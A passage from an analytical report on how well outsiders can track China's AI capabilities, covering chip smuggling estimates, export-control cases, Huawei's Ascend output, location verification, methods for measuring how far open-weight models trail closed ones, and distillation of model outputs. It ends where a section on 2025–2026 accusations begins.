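The other half of the estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by what each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass the open market. Its median is 700,000. The two halves roughly agree, but they use some of the same cases, and the second half's ranges for 2024 come from CNAS. A third estimate, by an analyst at ChinaTalk, has a median of 452,000 and also builds on the CNAS figure. Because the three estimates share sources, their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent.

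SemiAnalysis bases its estimate on chip production instead. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) uses the firm's model of where every AI chip goes to estimate that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, enough power for about 940,000 H100s by the H100 conversion. This is a more independent check, but the model is a commercial product that outsiders can't easily examine.

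Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is 12 times the 24,000 H100s that could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in four months. Whichever estimate is right, smuggling could have supplied enough chips for a Chinese developer to complete such a run, if one developer could collect them. That is far from certain, because many dealers sell a few hundred chips at a time. The wide range matters much more for predicting how many Chinese developers can train large models at once and how many users they can serve.

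Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres, which was generally legal before the November 2026 rule if the owner wasn't Chinese. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Chips rented abroad never enter China, so neither the trade comparison nor the smuggling estimates include them.

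### Missing chips and slow prosecutions

The allegation in Epoch AI's second-largest case is documented but uncertain. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it could find only about 86,000 chips. Grunewald reports that two of the eight data centre operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had checked more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If Nvidia is right, the alleged total behind Epoch AI's estimate drops from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000.

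The government had been looking into the company for some time. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The public record of charges, in cases that got that far, looks like this:

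| Case | What the company or its staff shipped | When | Charge, plea or settlement | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro employees | Servers worth $510 million, allegedly | April–May 2025 | March 2026 | 10–11 months |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s, allegedly | October 2024–January 2025 | November 2025 | 10–13 months |
| Hao Global | H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, including attempts | October 2024–May 2025 | October 2025, public in December | 7–14 months to publication |
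| Applied Materials | Chipmaking equipment worth $126 million | 2021–2022 | February 2026 | 3–5 years |

Prosecutors accuse employees of Super Micro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company, which passed much of it on to China. In the indictment, they specifically place $510 million of it there. A developer that received those servers in May 2025 could have finished a 90-day training run and released the model before anyone was charged.

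In July 2025, two or three months after the shipments and eight months before the indictment, the Financial Times reported that dealers had sold over $1 billion of banned chips in China since April. The report repeatedly mentioned Super Micro servers. Journalists can move faster than prosecutors because they don't have to prove a case in court and can talk to dealers who advertise openly. But they are less likely to find a large buyer that arranges its own supply.

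Smugglers generally hide the buyer behind intermediaries and misdescribe the goods. They have more trouble hiding that an obscure company is ordering more chips than it could use. In the Super Micro case, a Bangkok firm reportedly received at least $2.5 billion of servers. Grunewald points out that these would have needed over 100 MW of power, in a country whose data centres have a total capacity of only a few hundred megawatts. Nvidia or a server maker could compare an order's power needs with the country's data centre capacity before shipping, a year earlier than a prosecutor would.

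### Moonshot and the GB300

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused it of using banned chips. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Kratsios wrote on X that the company had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He said this broke American export rules. (He also accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, which is a separate matter.)

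Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) noted that neither had publicly addressed the chip allegation by 28 July. The accusation has two parts that need different evidence. Owning the servers would require a licence wherever they were. Using someone else's servers in Thailand might have been legal at the time, depending on who owned them and who controlled the owner.

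In November, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) gave more detail about Moonshot's hardware. It describes financing records, seen by Bloomberg, in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers in the western city of Qingyang for $64.8 million. The servers' owner describes itself as a drone distributor and bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the records and says it has no business relationship with the owner. Nvidia and Super Micro say they don't deal with the firms involved. Moonshot's name disappeared from the records after Bloomberg asked about them.

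Even if the records are accurate, they don't confirm Kratsios's claim. Moonshot would have signed the deal in August, after it released K3. The quantity is also small. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, and 256 B300s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly half of what DeepSeek-V3 needed.

The rental price is more informative. Bloomberg estimated that the rent was about four and a half times the American rate. A Chinese company would be unlikely to agree to that if it could easily get such chips elsewhere, so high rents suggest that the controls make the newest chips scarce. In September 2024 the Financial Times had found Nvidia chips cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which suggested that the controls had not made older models scarce. Rents are public more often than shipments are, and anyone trying to fake a shortage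 or a glut would have to change prices across the whole market.

*Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (Outlook India, November 2026) reported that researchers had found fingerprints of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. If the method is reliable, it could identify which developers used restricted chips, which trade data can't do. But it works only on finished models and wouldn't distinguish smuggled chips from rented ones.

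### SMIC's 7-nanometre chip

China also makes AI chips. The best-known early sign of how well it could do so was the processor in a Bitcoin-mining machine. In July 2022 the Canadian firm TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study their circuits, reported that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had made the processor with a 7-nanometre process. The most advanced process SMIC openly offered was 14 nanometres, an older generation that fits fewer circuits into the same area.

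The machine had been on sale since July 2021, so this sign went unreported for a year. On 29 August 2023, 13 months after the report, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC. TechInsights confirmed the chip's origin within a week. The phone shocked Washington, although the 2022 report had already shown that SMIC had such a process.

American officials had been paying attention to SMIC's progress. In July 2022 the Commerce Department told American equipment makers that they needed licences to supply Chinese factories producing chips more advanced than 14 nanometres. The previous limit had been 10. The October 2022 rules applied a similar limit more widely. But it was reasonable to doubt how much the mining chip proved, because such a chip is small and repeats the same simple circuit many times, so it can work despite defects that would ruin a phone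 processor. TechInsights itself described it as a possible stepping stone to a full 7-nanometre process.

After the phone came out, officials still doubted SMIC's capacity. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who was visiting China when sales began, told a congressional committee in September 2023 that she was upset but had no evidence that SMIC could make such chips "at scale". A working chip proved that SMIC had a process for making it, but not how many of its chips failed or how many it could make in a month. Officials treated the lack of evidence about failure rates and volume as reassuring.

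Equipment sales are a better guide to production volume. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits on silicon, reports its sales by shipping destination. China's share rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, as Chinese factories bought ahead of Dutch restrictions. Installing these machines and getting them working takes months, so the sales were an early sign that China's chip industry would grow. They didn't show how much of that industry would make AI chips, because most Chinese factories produce older, simpler chips.

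Equipment can also reach China indirectly. In 2021 and 2022, Applied Materials shipped machines to South Korea for assembly and then on to China without a licence. Press reports identified the customer as SMIC, which was developing its 7-nanometre process at the time. The Bureau of Industry and Security penalised Applied Materials in 2026 through a settlement, which is listed among the same notices as the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

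### How many AI chips Huawei makes

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and estimates of its 2025 output have differed by a factor of four. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported a plan to make 400,000 chips. In June, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000. In September, SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000.

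Much of the difference may come from a stockpile of dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits. The Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC had made Ascend dies for a customer that turned out to be supplying Huawei. TSMC alerted the US government in October 2024, after TechInsights took an Ascend chip apart. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had obtained 2.9 million of these dies. Huawei's main Ascend chip in 2025, the 910C, uses two, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.45 million chips without any dies from SMIC. An estimate based only on SMIC's factories would have been far too low.

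The US Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) responded in January 2025 by issuing additional due-diligence procedures for contract chip factories and for the companies that package finished chips. TSMC had already made the dies by then.

Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend series. Each 910C contains two dies, so counting dies as chips would double the 910C figure. The 910C's rated computing speed is about four fifths of an H100's, so 600,000 of them would equal about 480,000 H100s. That is also Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers brought into China in 2025. Huawei may have had trouble meeting its plan because each chip needs advanced memory, which the United States has restricted since December 2024.

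Huawei has reason to overstate its chip production, since high figures attract customers and suggest that American controls have failed. It also has reason to understate production so that Washington has less reason to restrict its suppliers. Until recently, Huawei's output was also a poor indicator of who could train a leading model. CNAS found that only two of the 22 notable Chinese models with known hardware by early 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. If that share rises, import data will become a worse guide to China's capabilities, even if nobody falsifies it.

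### Better data on where chips are and who uses them

Nvidia knows where it ships its chips but often loses track of them after a resale. CNAS proposes that sellers notify the government whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or transferred to a new owner. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* suggests a similar chain of records, with certified distributors, approved shipping companies, tagged shipments and digital waybills. Either system would produce data within days of a sale, compared with at least seven months for the prosecutions above. Both depend on the parties to a sale reporting it honestly.

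Location verification relies less on honesty. The chip would exchange a signed message with a trusted computer at a known place, and the time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, then

distance ≤ 200 × t / 2 kilometres.

If a server in southern Malaysia answers a computer in Singapore in 2 milliseconds, it is at most 200 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres from Singapore. Slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is and raise a false alarm, but nothing can make the signal travel faster. The owner could still cheat by giving another device a copy of the secret key that signs the chip's replies, so the method depends on how well the chip protects that key.

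Nvidia has strongly opposed compulsory hardware controls. In August 2025 it argued that building "kill switches" or back doors into chips would create permanent weaknesses that hackers could exploit and would damage trust in American technology. Foreign buyers do worry about back doors, and GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) notes that China's internet regulator was already asking whether American chips contained them. Data centre operators also object on privacy grounds, because regular reports would reveal where their hardware is and when they move it.

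The strong objection to kill switches mostly doesn't apply to a timing check, which needs no power to shut the chip down and no access to the customer's data, and can give a rough distance instead of an address. In December 2025, Nvidia showed that something similar is feasible by building optional software that lets customers see where their chips are. It won't catch smugglers, because they can decline to use it. CNAS suggests making regular proof of location a condition of an export licence, which would cover new chips but not the hundreds of thousands already in China. If a chip stopped responding, its seller would at least know within days.

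Location checks would not have settled whether Moonshot's use of chips in Thailand was legal, because they would have correctly shown that the chips were in Thailand. When chips are rented, the government needs to know who the customer is. The November 2026 rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign factories to investigate whether a customer has direct or indirect owners in China or another embargoed country. These checks can be hard to get right. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found a web of owners behind Megaspeed with possible ties to China, years after the company had become one of Nvidia's largest customers in the region.

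Customer checks also require cloud companies to collect ownership and usage records from many clients who have done nothing wrong. The companies may lose business to providers that ask for less, and the records would be worth stealing. Patel and colleagues support some restrictions but warn that badly designed ones would harm American interests. The new rule already applies only to "significant" amounts of computing, and setting the threshold near what a large training run needs would exempt most customers. A developer could still stay below it by splitting its work among several providers, unless a regulator could compare their records.

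More data will help only if somebody has time to examine it. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the Bureau of Industry and Security spent about $55 million a year enforcing all its export controls.

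## How many months open-weight models trail closed ones

Chip records are indirect evidence of who might build a strong model. Tests of finished models more directly measure something narrower, the capability lag, which is the time between a closed model being able to do something and anyone being able to download a model that can do it too. This lag is the usual estimate of how much time defenders get. Estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from about two to ten months, and much of that spread comes from differences in method.

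### Computing a lag

To compute a lag, choose a score on some test, find the dates on which the first closed model and the first open-weight model reached it, and subtract. If C(s) is the date when a closed model first scored at least s, and O(s) is the same date for open-weight models, then

lag(s) = O(s) − C(s).

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same benchmark scores on 20 January 2025, so the lag at those scores was 130 days.

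The length of the lag depends on what counts as a release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it to the day a developer publishes the weights. By that measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, counting from 23 April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. But Moonshot had made K3 available on its own servers 11 days before publishing the weights, so people could use the model after only 84 days.

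A single release can also close several gaps at once. Suppose closed models reach scores of 140, 145 and 150 on days 0, 100 and 200, and the first open model to pass 140 comes out on day 180 with a score of 144. A closed model first reached 144 on day 100, so the open model is 80 days behind at release. The public also waited 180 days for an open model that scored at least 140, and the average of those two gaps is 130 days. If no better open model appears until day 240, the lag grows from 80 days to 140 and averages 110 over that period. The same releases therefore give a lag of 80, 130 or 110 days, depending on the method. Raschka's lags at release are calculated like the 80-day figure, and Epoch AI has published averages calculated like the other two.

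### Looking backward and looking forward

The backward-looking lag is the time since a closed model first matched today's best open model, and the forward-looking lag is the time until an open model matches today's best closed one. Defenders mostly want to know the forward-looking lag, but they can measure only the backward-looking one now, because the forward-looking lag hasn't ended yet.

Estimating the forward-looking lag from recent closed models makes it look too short. Suppose open models take three months to match half of all new capabilities and nine months to match the rest, so the true average is six months. If an analyst looks at closed models from the past six months, open models will have matched some of the three-month capabilities but none of the nine-month ones. Averaging the lags for only the matched capabilities gives three months.

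One remedy is to keep gaps that haven't closed yet in the data and record them as "at least this long", as medical researchers do with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Another is the backward-looking method, which assigns each gap to the date when an open model closed it. This allows a fair comparison between today's lag and earlier ones, but defenders can't use it to estimate how long the newest capabilities will stay exclusive to closed models. On 3 December 2026, for example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the best open model by 368 points to 337 on the index that Raschka used, and nobody could yet say how long that gap would last.

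### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most tests are useful for only a short time because, as Epoch AI explains, they can't distinguish between models that all score 0% or all score 100%. Measuring lags over several years therefore requires a scale that outlasts any one test. Ho and colleagues built such a scale, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same approach.

Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is

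score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. If a closed model has a capability of 158, an open one has 150, and the steepness (a) is 0.2, then on a benchmark of difficulty 150 the closed model should score 83% and the open one 50%. On a benchmark of difficulty 120, both should score over 99%, so the result would be almost no help in telling which is better. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the recorded scores. Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same test, as long as other models connect the tests they did take.

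The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores only models with at least four benchmark results. It refits the whole index as new results arrive, so an unchanged model's score can move. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.6 in October 2025 and 142.2 in May 2026. A highly specialised model can get a low ECI even if it is very good in its own field, so a monitor who relied on the index alone could miss a model built for one dangerous task.

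Small differences in score can turn into large differences in months. In the May 2026 data, OpenAI's o3 has 147.3 points. Alibaba's Qwen3 reached 145.8 in July 2025, 100 days after o3's release, and Kimi K2.5 reached 148.2 in January 2026, 286 days after. The lag behind o3 is 100 days if the 1.5-point gap is treated as noise, or 286 days if an open model has to score higher than o3. It isn't clear which figure is right, since Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for K2.5 alone runs from 145 to 155.

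### Estimates from November 2024 to December 2026

The first widely reported estimate of the lag, about a year, came from an Epoch AI study led by Ben Cottier, which TIME described in November 2024. The study used individual benchmarks and training compute because the ECI did not exist yet. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. TIME suggested that Llama 4 could narrow the gap if Meta released it openly. The gap did narrow, but because of DeepSeek. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, later received an ECI of 139.3, compared with 132.7 for Llama 4 Maverick, which came out that April.

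In October 2025 Epoch AI used the ECI to compare models released since January 2023 and found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It averaged the lag across scores and ignored differences that were not statistically significant, so it counted DeepSeek-V2 (which scored 125) as having caught up with GPT-4 (126) after about 14 months. The average gap in score was 7 points, about the difference between o3 and GPT-5. Epoch AI warned that its estimate of the most recent gap was probably too large, because several new open models had too few test results to be scored.

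The lag between countries was longer. With data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4. The lag between countries differs from the lag between open and closed models, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. This is partly because Meta, an American company, had some of the best open models until mid-2024. The method also contributed, because the comparison of countries ignored only differences of up to one point and averaged over days.

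For January to May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months and by 8 points on its index (90% interval 7 to 11). For each day, it took the best open model and found the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. It tested significance by repeatedly resampling the benchmark results, refitting the index and comparing the two models. The open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these trials.

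That rule favors open models. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google had released in November 2025. Counting from Gemini 3 Pro's release, K2.6 was five months behind when it came out in April 2026 and a little over six by the end of May.

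Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as widening slightly since October 2025. The evidence for that is weak, because the new estimate of four months is well inside the interval around the earlier estimate of 3.5 months, and Epoch AI had changed from averaging over scores to averaging over days.

In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a website that tracks 324 open models, estimated that the best of them were 3.4 months behind closed ones. The estimate is based on the Intelligence Index, a set of tests combined by the company Artificial Analysis. Nathan Lambert, at Interconnects, has estimated that the gap is about six months and holding steady.

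Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months in September from the evaluation group METR's data on task length. METR measures how long a task would take a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. By Mozilla's calculation, the best closed models could do tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and that length had been doubling every 5.5 months for closed models. The lag is then

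5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

Mozilla also found a gap of five ECI points on 1 September. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of task length, so the two measures roughly agree. According to Epoch AI's *Models*, Anthropic released a model scoring 164 on 1 September, and OpenAI released one scoring 166 on 3 September. The best earlier model had scored 163, so the gap probably grew by about three points in a few days without any change in the open models. Mozilla says the gap "resets every release cycle".

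The most recent figure comes from Raschka, who used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is designed to be consistent across models released years apart. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days are the time since then. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

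| Published | Scale | What the figure describes | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Individual benchmarks | Best open model at the time | About 12 months |
| October 2025 | ECI | Average over scores since 2023 | 3.5 months |
| Data to December 2025 | ECI | Chinese models behind American ones, average over days since 2023 | 7 months |
| May 2026 | ECI | Average over days, January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the strict rule) |
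| June 2026 | Intelligence Index | Best open model at the time | 3.4 months |
| September 2026 | METR task length | Fitted trends | 4.4 months |
| 3 December 2026 | Progress Index | Best open model that day | 93 days |

The table doesn't show a steady trend. Most of the fall from 12 months to 3.5 must come from the difference in method, because both figures cover 2023 and most of 2024.

For early warning, the lag on the day an open model is released is more useful than an average over days, because the release is when the capability spreads. Four of the flagship open models in Raschka's chart trailed closed models at release by 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1), 95 days (Kimi K3) and 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro). The average is 90 days, the same as the usual deadline for fixing a software flaw, so a vendor that starts work when a closed model appears will sometimes finish after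 the open one is released. The lag in hacking has been longer.

### Why Llama 3.1 was both 16 months and 71 days behind

Llama 3.1 405B came out on 23 July 2024. Epoch AI's 2024 study put it 16 months behind closed models because it compared Llama with the original GPT-4, released in March 2023. Raschka puts the gap at 71 days, which matches the time since GPT-4o's release on 13 May 2024. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the gap at zero, because it counted Llama as statistically level with the leading closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

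All three figures are defensible. The closed frontier hardly moved in the year after GPT-4, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o are only about two points apart on the ECI. An open model that passed GPT-4 by a small margin therefore also passed 14 months of closed releases. During such a plateau, moving the target score by two points can change the measured lag by more than a year.

The figures also measure different things. An investor who wants to know how close Meta was to its rivals in July 2024 should use 71 days or zero. A defender worried about something GPT-4 could do needs to know how long an open model took to match it. By the ECI, that was about 14 months, because DeepSeek-V2 reached GPT-4's level before Llama did.

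The headline lag counts from the release of the newest closed model that an open release has matched, so it understates the adaptation buffer for older capabilities. A recent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose headline lag was 64 days because it matched Fable 5.1. It also matched the older Fable 5, which had been out for 148 days. Defenders who began preparing when Fable 5 appeared could therefore have had up to 148 days to adapt, if no other open model had reached Fable 5's level sooner.

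In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. This delay is closer to what defenders need to know. The researchers ran most of the tests themselves and chose different ones for each era because old benchmarks no longer distinguish the leading models. In their account, a closed developer jumps ahead with a new method, others work out the method, and the gap closes until the next jump.

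Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era. The cycle is plausible, and R1's pursuit of o1 fits it well. The halving is less certain, because three eras give only two ratios and they chose the eras, models and tests after seeing how events turned out. If the halving did continue, the first months after a new kind of capability appeared would become the most valuable time for defenders, even though they would know least about the capability then.

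### Larger gaps on private tests

Developers can raise a benchmark score without making a model generally better, by training it on similar questions or adjusting it until the score rises. The questions and answers may also get into the training data by accident, which researchers call contamination. All of this is more likely when the questions are public. If it happens more with open-weight models than with closed ones, the lag will look shorter on public tests than on private ones.

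In 2026, researchers compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. They set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured how long after the first closed model crossed each threshold an open-weight model did. After they removed duplicates and cases where an important model had not been tested, about 110 lags remained. The recent lags were four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

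That is good evidence that open-weight developers train towards the tests, but the private tests also differed from the public ones in what they measured. All three reasoning benchmarks were private, for example, so open models may just be worse at reasoning. The best comparison would use a single test with some questions published and others kept secret.

Hosting can also make open models look worse than they are. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions, but those companies sometimes introduce subtle faults when running a model. Testing on the developer's own servers might give better results, but it would reveal the questions to the developer.

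Contamination of closed models' test results can also exaggerate the gap. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning tests had to send supposedly secret questions to closed models through their developers' interfaces. If either exposure helped closed models, they crossed the thresholds too early and the measured lag is too long. Luck also lengthens the measured lag. The first model to cross a threshold is often one that happened to score unusually well, and closed models usually have more chances to do so because testers run more of them.

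Nobody knows how large these problems are, so the figure of eight to ten months can't be corrected for them. Other evidence suggests that the true lag is longer than public tests show, though perhaps not eight to ten months. Epoch AI also says that its four-month estimate may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that few developers are likely to have trained for, which uses 60 photos of IKEA furniture during assembly.

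The lag also depends on the skill. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects that a single "distance" hides which capabilities the open models have. In Mozilla's figures for the summer of 2026, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of work in a computer terminal, almost level with a leading OpenAI model at 88.8. On professional tasks that graders compared in pairs, it trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which means Fable 5 would win about 63% of the comparisons by the usual Elo formula. The gap was wider on finding several facts in a very long text, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

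Training models towards tests produces false alarms for monitors. High scores on a public benchmark may make a capability look available to everyone months before an open model can use it on real work. To find out whether open models have a particular dangerous capability, monitors should test for it with unpublished questions.

### A forecast for 3 December 2026

On 22 June 2026 Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, published *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. Dborin (2026) plotted the lag between open-weight and closed models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero around 3 December 2026.

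Dborin did not take the forecast very seriously, and he argues against it in the second half of the same post. He repeated the calculation for 18 measures, including the Intelligence Index, and averaged the results. The average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months for the whole period. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other measures had grown moderately.

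Raschka put the gap at 93 days for the exact date in the forecast, so open-weight models had not caught up and the forecast was wrong. The comparison isn't exact, because Raschka used the Progress Index rather than the Intelligence Index. Nobody can now repeat the test exactly, because Artificial Analysis has since changed the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, a weighted average of nine evaluations, while Mozilla was still using version 4.1.1 in September. But a gap of 31 points on the Progress Index is too large to attribute to the choice of scale.

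The flat average did slightly better than the trend line. Five months is about 150 days, so the average missed by 57 days, while the trend line, which forecast zero, missed by 93. If Dborin's line had reached zero on 4 November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, the trend line would have been closer. A single date is a poor test because the lag grows by a day every day and drops with each new release. It would be better to forecast the average lag over a quarter, or the lag at the next major release, and to name the index and its version in advance.

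The mix of tests in an index affects the measured lag more than how the index scales them. Rescaling leaves the models in the same order, so it doesn't change when one model first matched another, but adding more coding tests can change the order. In Dborin's data, an index with a lot of coding would show open models catching up, while one without coding would show them falling behind.

The measures even show opposite trends. On the June website, which also uses the Intelligence Index, the gap was widest at 9.8 months when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and it has narrowed since. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was narrowest around the release of R1 a month later, and it has widened since. R1 was much better than V3 at reasoning, which may explain the contrast in that month but doesn't explain why the trends have differed for about a year and a half.

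Mozilla's figures allow a similar extrapolation. Task length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would close the 1.74-fold gap in about 11 months, around August 2027. Mozilla makes no such forecast and calls its calculation simplified. Cloutier and colleagues give a reason to doubt any such extrapolation: a trend fitted only to the part of a cycle when the gap is narrowing will always reach zero. Of Dborin's two results, a steady lag of a few months was the more reasonable forecast in June 2026, and it still is.

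### Closed models that nobody outside can test

All these estimates date a closed capability from a model's release, but the developer had the model before then and may have others that it never releases. In the lag formula, C(s) is the earliest date on which any closed model reached the score, so including hidden models can make it earlier but never later. If outsiders have dated the open model correctly, open models therefore trail the true frontier by at least the published lag.

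A closed model can exist before its release for as long as the lag measured from that release. OpenAI announced o3 and its test results on 20 December 2024 but didn't release the model, in a somewhat different version, until 16 April 2025. Kimi K2.5 passed o3 on the ECI 286 days after the release, or 403 days after the announcement. The public at least knew that o3 existed before its release, whereas DeepMind kept Gopher secret for a year.

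Comparisons of open and closed models leave some models out. Epoch AI includes only those with enough public test results, and notes that leading developers hold back models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Raschka counts only publicly available ones. A comparison limited to public models would have left out Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's partners were already using it but the company was withholding it from the public.

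Gaps in testing can also make a lag look too long. DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, but the data Epoch AI published at the end of May had no ECI score for it. If V4-Pro was better than Kimi K2.6, open models were closer to the released frontier than the four-month estimate suggests. This error usually shrinks with time, because anyone can download an open model and test it. Outsiders can't test a closed model that its developer hasn't released.

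Open-weight developers also hold models back. Moonshot, for example, had Kimi K3 before the public did. If an open-weight and a closed developer wait about equally long, the lag between their release dates may roughly match how far apart their research is. But that published lag understates how long a capability exists before the public can download it, by the length of the closed developer's delay. If that delay is four months and the published lag is three, the capability existed for seven months before the public could download it. Defenders can use the first four months only if the developer tells them about the capability, as Anthropic told its partners in Project Glasswing.

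## Copying through model outputs: what AI providers can see

When a provider opens a closed model to customers, its rivals can become customers too. They can't download the weights, but they can collect the model's answers and train their own models on them. The provider keeps records of this traffic, which may show which skills a rival is trying to copy before it releases anything.

### How a student model learns from a teacher

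In distillation, researchers call the original model the teacher and its imitator the student. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. In the classical method, which *DistillGuard* (2026) traces to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities by minimising

loss = −Σ p(x) log q(x),

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x and q(x) is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives "rises" 70%, "falls" 20% and "stays" 10%. A developer who can see those numbers can teach the student all three at once. Customers of a closed model usually see only the word it picked, so their student needs many more examples to learn that "falls" was also plausible.

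Even so, a few thousand good answers can be useful. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a November 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Written-out reasoning is especially valuable because the student model can learn the steps as well as the result, so companies usually hide most of it from users. Developers can also have a teacher model grade the student's answers or write practice tasks for reinforcement learning. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), copying one valuable skill is a particular threat to providers because the copier can use all its queries on that skill.

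Distillation still requires chips and a base model. The Shanghai researchers started from a model that Alibaba had already trained at great expense. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses Moonshot AI's own architecture, so Moonshot had to train a very large model whether or not it also used Claude's answers. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* names the number of outputs and the available compute as two factors in how capable the student model becomes.

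Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and many open-weight licences let anyone distil the models they cover. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to build competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid doing so without permission. Breaking those terms is not necessarily theft. LawAI, a legal research group, objects that theft is taken for granted in much of the debate, and several AI experts pointed out in July 2026 that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

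### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

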